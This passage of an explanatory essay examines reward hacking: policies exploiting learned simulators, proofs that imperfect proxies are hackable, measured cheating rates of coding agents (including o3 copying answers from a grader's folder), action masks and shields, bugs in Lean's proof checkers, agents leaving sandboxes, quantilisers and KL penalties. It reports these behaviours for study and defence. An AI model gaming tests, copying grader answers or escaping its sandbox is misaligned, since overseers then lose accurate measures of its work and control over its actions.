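| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
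| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policy with the best simulated score did slightly worse in the real game than moving at random, which scores 210. It was trained at a temperature of 0.10, where the simulator nearly always picked the most likely next frame. That frame never contained a new fireball, so the monsters didn't shoot whatever the agent did. At higher temperatures fireballs appeared, and the added randomness made it harder to find movements that reliably suppressed them. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from. Simulated scores alone weren't enough to identify the best temperature, so adding randomness works as a remedy only if the policy can be tested in the real environment.

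In the games, the StarCraft agents really did win the battles and the seekers found the hiders. An exploit of a learned simulator, by contrast, is useless outside the simulator, where the designers want to use the policy.

### Why learned simulators are easy to exploit

A learned simulator only approximates its environment throughout, whereas the flaws in a hand-written one are often in particular places, such as the corner where the ramps disappeared. It is least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data, and a policy keeps reaching such situations as it learns new behaviour. The simulator's errors also accumulate, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. Ha and Schmidhuber point to a further weakness in their own design, which gave the policy the simulator's internal state as an input, like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

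A simulator's errors will mislead a search even when they favour no particular policy. Suppose that every policy would really earn 10, and that the simulator's estimate for each one contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The estimate for a randomly chosen policy is right on average, but training keeps the policy with the highest estimate, which usually has a large error in its favour. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best-looking of 100 policies appears to earn an average of 10 + 2 × 2.51 ≈ 15. For 10,000 policies, the average maximum is 3.85, so the best-looking one appears to earn about 17.7 on average, although it would really earn 10.

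The mistake does no harm here, because all the policies are equally good. But suppose we add one that really earns 14. It gets the highest estimate about 32% of the time against 100 ordinary policies, but only about 4% of the time against 10,000. A wider search therefore makes the best policy less likely to be chosen.

Similar policies tend to share the same errors, so 10,000 similar candidates inflate the result less than they would if their errors were independent, as the calculation assumes. But training changes a policy step by step in whatever direction raises the predicted return, rather than drawing policies at random, and this can lead it straight towards the simulator's errors.

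### What a proof can and can't rule out

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if some policy A earns more than some policy B in the simulator but less in reality. It proves that, when policies can vary continuously, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality, or all policies earn the same in either the simulator or reality. This remains true if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

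The proof is based on small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change raises the simulated return fastest, and one raises the true return fastest. If those directions differ at any policy, some small change raises the simulated return but lowers the true return, so the simulation ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If the directions are the same at every policy, the two returns rank all policies identically.

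Earlier work on reward functions showed that for a finite list of policies, with minor exceptions, there is always a proxy reward that differs non-trivially from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the same guarantee fails for simulators.

These theorems say that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that training will find it or that the difference will matter. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Take rewards between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the simulator can misjudge the probability of any result of an action. A reversal is larger than ε if one policy leads by more than ε in the simulator and trails by more than ε in reality. None can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

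H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. If the simulator's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point (δ = 0.01), the guarantee covers an effective horizon of 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps requires errors of at most about a hundredth of a percentage point. Video simulators for robots predict hundreds of steps and are far less accurate than that in unfamiliar situations, so any assurance about them has to come from tests.

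### Robots trained in learned simulators

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) names exploitation of the simulator as the central risk of training robots in a learned simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), by the independent researcher Singh, shows how this can happen. Singh rebuilt a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, trained policies in several versions of it, and tested them in a conventional physics simulation.

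Policies trained in three of the rebuilt versions had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but fell over in every test. A policy trained in the version the original developers released had a predicted return of only 2.07, but fell in just 10% of its tests. The recordings used to train the rebuilt versions contained 10,000 time steps of walking and no falls, so these simulators almost never predicted a fall, even for policies that always fell in the physics tests. The failed policies also strayed about seven times as far from the recorded data as a policy that could walk.

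A common remedy is to penalise uncertainty. At each step, the simulator makes several predictions, using parts that started from different random values, and the training code subtracts the disagreement between these predictions from the reward. The predictions tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the penalty encourages the policy to stay in familiar situations. The original developers used this method to train policies that could transfer to a real robot. When Singh added the penalty to a version trained on the same small recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every test.

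A larger simulator, trained on 6 million steps, led to a new exploit. The uncertainty penalty outweighed anything a policy could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated episode immediately, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh blames this partly on mistakes in how he built and trained that simulator. The result shows that policies can exploit an uncertainty penalty too, since it is part of the reward, but it doesn't show that such penalties fail in general.

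More accurate predictions from a simulator don't guarantee better policies. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the test physics. All 18 then predicted both one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. A more useful check was whether a policy already known to walk still walked in each simulator, but a team building its first simulator may not have such a policy.

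Other work tries to control where a policy trains and what the simulator learns from. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, train robot arms inside a model that generates video. They describe cases in which the video shows a successful grasp while the real gripper misses, so that training rewards a failure. They use two main remedies:

- They start many simulated attempts shortly before the difficult moment, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors build up on the way to it.
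- Once the policy has improved, they record how it behaves in the actual environment and retrain the simulator on those recordings. This matters because the new policy reaches situations that the old one never did.

On a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time. Further training in an earlier learned simulator raised this to 50.9%, and the method of Jiang and colleagues raised it to 69.5%. The difference was largest on long tasks, where the earlier method did not improve on the original 13.8% success rate and the new one reached 35.8%. The new method also used a better video model, so not all of the gain comes from the two remedies. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds another remedy, using a separate model to detect stretches of badly wrong video so that training can penalise them.

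The selection effect suggests a different approach, which is to look for the simulator's errors before a policy exploits them. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train the simulator against an opponent policy that finds the regions where the simulator's errors matter most, then collect more data there. In their experiments on control tasks, this cut prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation performed nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible policies.

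Whichever remedy developers choose, they need evidence from outside the simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that some systems now use the same learned model to train and evaluate a policy. A policy that exploits the model's errors will pass the evaluation because of those same errors.

### How often does this happen?

The cases from Dharna and colleagues can't show how often learned systems exploit such gaps. They chose 26 accounts because the behaviour was surprising, including that of a simulated walker that moved without using its feet. Agents that learned what they were supposed to learn weren't collected, so there is no total to compare the 26 with. Retelling can also change a story. In their version, the hiders that ran off with a wall always won, but according to Packt Hub's summary, hiders learned to run away only "in rare cases". We know how many runs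 there were in the radio experiment, which is unusual, but Bird and Layzell don't say how many of them ended in a receiver. The anecdotes do show that such exploits are possible, which is enough to refute a designer's claim that an agent could never leave the intended game.

Researchers have begun to measure exploitation rates for language-model agents that write code and operate computers. Some of these figures show how many tasks can be exploited. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without letting them see the code that checks the answers. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test set, they found exploits for 47 of 89 tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports another audit, in which 323 of 1,968 similar tasks (16%)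 were exploitable.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that how often agents use such gaps is a separate question. Answering it requires records of what the agents did. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some cheating by all three commercial coding agents it tested. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, more capable ones cheated less, though the study couldn't rule out that cheating had merely moved to harder tasks.

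Exploits can occur unevenly in ways that an average rate doesn't show. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted gaps in text games so that a program could count every use of them. In series of ten word puzzles, where the model kept its memory between puzzles, it almost always looked up the hidden solution again after doing so once. An average rate of 10% could therefore mean occasional cheating in most series or constant cheating in a few.

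Most measured rates of cheating are also, if anything, too low, because automated monitors miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore presents its figures as lower bounds, and the US standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its own.

For policies trained in learned simulators, the closest thing to an exploitation rate comes from Singh, who found that 8 of 33 simulators produced policies that walked. The other 25 don't show how often policies exploit simulators, because he deliberately tested many simulators near the point where walking broke down, and some policies failed by standing still.

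## Does giving a system fewer actions keep it within its design?

If designers can't write a reward that is safe to maximise, they can try to limit what the system is able to do. A theorem about reward hacking gives this idea some support, but it requires a limited set of policies, which a short list of actions doesn't guarantee.

### When a higher proxy score can't mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards for the same environment: the proxy that training maximises and the true reward, which measures what the designers want. They call the pair hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, even if some switches raise the expected proxy return and leave the expected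 true return unchanged.

Take four policies with these scores:

| Policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

If only A, B and C are available, the pair is unhackable. Moving from A to B raises the proxy score without lowering the true score, and moving from B to C raises both. Once D is also available, the pair is hackable, and a search that maximises the proxy will pick D, the worst of the four policies.

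The theorem concerns policies that choose each action with some probability. Over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. These are the same conditions as for learned simulators. Neither case helps a designer much, because training can't use a constant proxy to tell better policies from worse ones, and the designer was already unable to write a proxy that ranks every policy correctly.

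Even the set of A, B and C stops being safe once policies can be random. Suppose a policy tosses a biased coin before each episode to choose A with probability 55% and C with probability 45%. Its proxy score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.9, and its true value is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45. Switching from this mixture to B raises the proxy score to 2 but cuts the true value to 1. The theorem also covers policies that can't remember a coin toss and have to randomise again at every step, though the proof is harder. As with simulators, it doesn't help to consider only policies close to the best, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

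If a system can choose from only a finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they take each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true value. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

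Cutting the actions from four to two still allows infinitely many random policies, so it doesn't get a designer out of the theorem's reach, but ruling out randomness does. The 5 by 5 grid has 24 squares besides the goal, where no move is needed, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) policies that always make the same move from the same square. If the agent can only go right or down, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which leaves far less room for a policy like D. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer may have written a different one.

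Removing actions can't create a badly ranked pair, because any two remaining policies were there before, but it can still make the outcome worse. Suppose a fifth policy, E, has a proxy score of 5 and a true value of 5, so a thorough search picks E. If the designers remove an action that E depends on, the same search picks D.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the pair would never come up in training. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser criterion, under which a policy trained on the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it has a lower true return than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If B is the base policy, choosing D is reward hacking but choosing C isn't.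 Skalse and colleagues conclude that in practice designers have to limit either the set of policies or how hard the system searches it.

### Experiments with coarser actions and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how reward hacking depends on an agent's abilities. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, varying network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored them on the true reward.

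As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of the five, it dropped sharply at a certain network size, as the agent switched to different behaviour. One agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a motorway, and its proxy rewarded high average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. With a small network, the agent merged its cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. With a larger network, it stopped its cars on the slip road, leaving their passengers stuck, so that the many cars already on the motorway could keep their speed.

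Pan and colleagues varied the action space by rounding each acceleration that a traffic agent chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, for instance, 0.7 becomes 0.5. Finer steps left the proxy score roughly the same and lowered the true reward, so a coarser action space kept the agent closer to its design. But they tried this in only one environment with one size of network, and rounding makes actions less precise without changing what kinds of things the agent can do.

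Across environments, the number of actions was a poor predictor of whether an agent would stay within its design. The Riverraid agents had 18 actions, and larger networks didn't lower the true reward under either proxy, although some agents used a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. The COVID agent had only three actions: tighten the restrictions, relax them or leave them alone. Its proxy left out political consequences, and agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of an outbreak.

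It is debatable how bad these results were. The larger COVID networks kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but counted as failures because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward. The insulin agents similarly reduced medical risk but gave more insulin, at a higher total cost to the patient. The traffic results were more clearly bad, because the car never joined the motorway.

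In *SpecBench* (2026), a later test of language-model coding agents on long tasks, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no model closed the gap completely. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite for larger networks. A likely reason for the difference is that a strong language model can often infer the purpose of a specification, whereas the traffic networks had only the reward to learn from.

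Even so, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found plenty of reward hacking among language models that could only move around a small grid. They converted into text the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, which have a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In one gridworld, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to do the same, reaching a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The models had done badly on both scores before training, so the gap came from training.

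The failure was partly due to the prompts in these experiments, which didn't mention the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one larger model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A reasoning model from the same family scored 48 without that instruction.

Taking actions away would not have helped here, because the boat needs the same moves to cheat as to complete a lap. Restrictions can help when an exploit requires something the task doesn't. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log file. It noticed a folder meant for the grading software and copied the answers from it. When the folder was removed, o3 extracted the records honestly.

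The benchmark combined this kind of restriction with stricter grading, checks on each step and randomised intermediate results. Together these measures cut the average exploit rate across 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Restricting file access alone cut exploits by 37%. In a separate comparison, making the tasks harder without changing the loopholes made exploits more common across the set of models. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

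### Masks and shields

Developers often restrict actions with a mask. A policy network gives each action a score, and software turns these scores into probabilities. The mask comes in between:

1. A hand-written rule lists the actions that are allowed in the current state.
2. The software replaces the score of every other action with minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.
3. The probabilities of the allowed actions grow in proportion until they add up to 1.
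4. The system draws its action from these probabilities.

If a network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to left, right and down, masking "left" raises right to 0.6 and down to 0.4. Training with a mask doesn't teach the network to avoid the masked action, because the agent never takes that action or experiences its consequences. The mask limits what the agent can do without changing what it aims for, so if someone later removes the mask, the network may choose that action straight away.

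A rule about the current move can also miss dangers further ahead. A car that is one metre from a wall and travelling at 50 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer do anything about it. Shielding handles such cases by working out in advance which states are safe:

1. The designers list the forbidden states, such as a crash. They also supply a model that gives, for every state and action, all the states that might come next.
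2. A program starts with all the states that aren't forbidden. It deletes any state in which every available action might lead out of the set.
3. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to lead to another remaining state.
4. When the system runs, the shield checks each action that the policy proposes. If all the possible next states are in the safe set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes one that passes.

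A system that starts in the safe set will then stay there, whatever its policy. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can give, but it holds only if the model includes everything that can happen. Suppose the top-right corner of the grid is forbidden, and the designers build a shield from a model with walls at the edges because they don't know that the edges wrap around. The agent starts in the top-left corner and proposes to move left. The model predicts that it will hit the wall and stay where it is, so the shield allows the move, and the agent wraps around to the forbidden square.

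A simple mask blocking moves off the edge would have prevented this. But designers who believed the walls would stop the agent would have had little reason to add one, except perhaps to reduce wasted moves.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents that write software can exploit omissions in the requirements or in the model of the environment. Agents try solutions far faster than people do, and they learn more about what the checks accept from each error message. A shield can have both kinds of omission, since the designers may leave out a forbidden state or a possible transition. A system trained behind the shield will tend to find the omission if doing so increases its reward.

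If an agent has a command line, even listing the actions to block is hard, because very different commands can have the same effect. An agent that can't use the delete command can still erase a file's contents, or write a short program that deletes the file.

### Checking the result instead

Another approach is to let the system propose anything, then accept only proposals that pass strict checks. Mathematics has the strictest checks. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does this because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small part of its software, the kernel, checks them.

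On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They applied four tests from a blog post that had appeared nine days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

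- The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

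In Skalse and colleagues' terms, "Lean accepts a proof of this statement" is a proxy for "the hypothesis is true and here is a proof". The two rank all outputs almost identically, which is the only useful case the theorem allows when the set of policies is unrestricted. So it didn't matter how the AI found the proof or how many strange ideas it tried. Few other tasks have a check like this, because it requires an exact statement of what people want, which doesn't exist for good traffic policy.

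Checking a system's output also doesn't restrict what the system does while it works. A prover with access to a computer could leave its sandbox and still produce a valid proof. Some computer-using agents left their sandboxes in 2026 while doing other tasks.

### Flaws in the checker and errors in the statement

Checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled one type of definition.

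The false proof also got past nanoda, the main independent checker. The version Kumar used was a week old and had a different bug, and the proof used an expression that triggered both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura soon gave some examples. An AI specialising in security had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, but an outdated one can fail when it is needed.

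Some people suggested removing the Lean features that made the attack possible. De Moura calls this misguided, because the part of Lean that constructs proofs is untrusted by design. An attacker could bypass that part by writing the compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory, so the kernel must be able to reject bad proofs by itself. This is a good argument against relying on limits to a system's actions wherever a strict check is possible.

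Errors can also arise outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for cutting up text. The bug allowed a nonsensical proof of a few lines to appear with the marks that Lean gives to a correct one. It affected versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland lists as the version that compiled the Riemann proof. Successful compilation alone would therefore have been weaker evidence than it sounds. The final checks used an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, and some of the checkers are written in other programming languages.

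Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so there is also a version in the language Rust, where the same bugs are unlikely to occur.

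None of these cases shows an AI system cheating a proof checker without being asked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try to exploit Lean unless asked to. This is one developer's experience, but Breitner spent much of 2026 on this problem. Coding agents readily exploit weaker checks, so it would be rash to assume that this will last.

A perfect checker still can't tell whether the statement is the one people had in mind. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis deliberately wrote a version that uses subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean gives 0 for any result that would be negative. As a result, 3 + 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers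 correctly accepted the proof, because this statement is true, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis examined, 3 + 3 equals only one, which is 6.

A formal proof of the right statement may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the Lean code doesn't confirm each step of the written proof.

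### Systems confined to one domain

Most work has no such checker, which makes it attractive to build systems that are powerful in one area and have no effect outside it. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* proposes that an optimiser can be arbitrarily strong and still safe if it optimises only certain aspects of the world. Dovetail compares this to an electric cable, which carries enough energy to do great damage but which engineers understand well enough to know that the energy will stay inside. This is a hypothesis, and Dovetail only speculates that systems theory could help define such optimisers precisely.

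AlphaGo comes close to what Dovetail describes, because more computing power makes it search the same tree more thoroughly. The comparison with electricity is less convincing for systems that are still learning, because current doesn't adapt to weak points in a cable's insulation, but training keeps any change that raises the score, including one that exploits a gap in the barrier.

Proposals for "bounded AI" call for a system that is good enough at one kind of work to be valuable, but too weak at other things, such as manipulating people or breaking into computers, to cause a catastrophe. Its operators should also be able to notice harmful effects and stop them in time. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system can be very useful.

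This plan works only if the useful abilities can be separated from the dangerous ones. That seems plausible for protein structures but much less so for computer security, where finding and repairing a flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it. The designers must also understand the domain well enough to predict what could go wrong. That requirement rules out some of the work people most want help with, including much of the research on AI safety.

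How much a restriction reduces a system's usefulness depends on the task. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, cutting off access to the grader's files barely reduced the agents' usefulness, because they had no legitimate use for those files. An assistant that can't send email or run programs is safer in some respects, but users often want it to do those things. Developers will be under pressure to add such actions one at a time, and each addition enlarges the set of outcomes the system can reach.

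A narrow action space also doesn't limit the effects of people or machines acting on the output. The COVID agent of Pan and colleagues could only raise, lower or maintain restrictions on a five-stage scale, but each change affected the behaviour of a whole simulated population. Its test runs lasted 200 steps, which allows 3²⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁵) sequences of actions, although many of them produce the same restrictions because the scale has only five stages. If a government automatically followed such an agent's advice, these three actions would be enough to close schools or fill hospitals.

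Text can have even wider effects, because it can contain instructions for people and code for machines. The Riemann proof was a set of Lean text files, which can contain code that runs during compilation, and dozens of people compiled it on their own computers within a day of its release. An AI system that could only write a proof could therefore have run code on all of those computers. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against this by running their checkers on an export that any malicious code in the files could not have reached.

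## Do limits on search strength and time horizon help?

Designers who can't safely narrow what a system is able to do can limit how hard training searches for a high score, or how far ahead the system looks. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, makes an early argument for searching less. It imagines people choosing a future by inspecting possible worlds and picking the one that looks best. Any inspection is far simpler than a whole world, so some terrible worlds would pass it. Armstrong calls a world that looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering a siren world. In the thought experiment an evil AI designs one, but a search through all possible worlds would find siren worlds even without the AI.

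Armstrong also describes "marketing worlds", which score as high as possible on inspection but may be good or bad. A good world is unlikely to score as high, because happy people don't devote their time to showing an inspector that they are happy.

Suppose that one candidate in a million is a marketing world, and that it looks better on inspection than every ordinary candidate. People who pick the best-looking of 1,000 random candidates will choose a marketing world about 0.1% of the time. With a million candidates the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. Now suppose that 1% of candidates, including the marketing worlds, look good enough to accept, and that people choose at random from that 1%. The chance of choosing a marketing world is then 1 in 10,000, however many candidates they look through.

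Armstrong recommends something like this random choice, or a smaller search. A thousand random worlds would probably include no good ones, so he suggests considering only the 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) worlds that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. He expects these to include an acceptable world but no marketing world, as long as none of the decisions switches on an AI that tries to pass the inspection. Whether he is right depends on how rare marketing worlds are, which nobody knows. If one world in a million were a marketing world, a random set of that size would contain about 33 of them.

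One reader objected that nobody can search through whole worlds. Armstrong replied that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan, then approve or reject the plan after a glance at those results. A milder version of the problem already appeared in the experiment where human feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them right more often.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed random choice among good options into a method with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the method with the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, chooses an action as follows:

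1. The designers supply a trusted distribution, which says how likely each action would be if, for example, a careful human trader were choosing.
2. The quantiliser ranks the actions by their proxy score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

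Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)h(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If one trusted action in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic action each time it chooses. Over 100 choices, the risk is at most about 1%.

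The last figure assumes that the trusted risk stays at one in a million for every choice, even in situations that the quantiliser's earlier choices created, which may not be true. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps in a row, each harmless by itself, and the trusted trader would take each step one time in 100, and so all three one time in a million. If each step ranks highest, a quantiliser with q at 1% can take all three every time, causing the catastrophe. Applying the method once to complete plans restores the limit of 1 in 10,000, but leaves less room to improve on the trader.

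Taylor also proved that the quantiliser gets the highest expected score possible when designers know only the average harm of the trusted distribution and want to guarantee at most 1/q times as much. Any method that makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution would break this guarantee if all the harm came from that action.

The drawback is that a quantiliser also rarely picks unusually good actions. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. A quantiliser that drew on human moves with q at 1% would have played it at most one time in 100. Playing it reliably would require a q of 1/10,000, which could let a one-in-a-million catastrophe happen one time in 100.

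A simple way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw 100 actions from a model that imitates trusted people and take the best. No action then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the model. Training a network to behave like a quantiliser is harder, and a reply in the comments on a newsletter by the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit. They start with a reference model that has learned to imitate text, and then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward based on human ratings. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

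E[reward] − λ × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here π(x) is the probability that the new policy produces output x, π₀(x) is the reference model's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in units called nats. It is zero if the two policies are the same.

Suppose the reference model does something with probability p, and the new policy always does it but keeps the relative probabilities of the outputs that do it unchanged. Each of those outputs is then 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p). A budget of B nats is therefore enough to make an event of probability e^−B certain. That probability is 1 in 22,026 for 10 nats and about 2 in a billion for 20 nats. Over a text of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), 20 nats is less than 0.08 per token, so a loose limit can look strict when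 stated per token.

A quantiliser with q at 1% has a KL divergence of at most ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats from its base distribution, and it limits a one-in-a-million action to a probability of 0.01%. But other policies with the same 4.6-nat budget can raise that action's probability to about 38%. The quantiliser limits every action separately, whereas KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use the whole budget on one bad action.

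KL penalties do ensure that an action that is impossible under the reference model remains impossible at any finite divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compare this with limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A 5% limit on that distance would let a policy take the highest-scoring action 5% of the time even if the reference model would never take it.

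### When the reference model is an imitation

The reference model imitates people who may never do a certain terrible thing, but a finite amount of data can't rule it out, so the model gives it some small probability. A policy that might do the terrible thing can then stay close to the model in KL divergence while being infinitely far from the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an ideal imitator. Theirs considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument goes roughly like this:

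1. Take some simple event that has never happened, such as the agent being about to send its first email to the White House.
2. One possible explanation of the data is that people behave as observed until this event, and then switch to maximising the agent's reward.
3. The event hasn't happened yet, so this explanation fits the data exactly as well as the one without a switch.
4. Its program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. If that takes n bits, the imitator must give the explanation at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the one without a switch.
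5. Reinforcement learning can seize on this possibility. It pays a one-off KL cost that depends on n, and then almost nothing for the rest of the agent's life.

More data barely helps, because the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complicated over time more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

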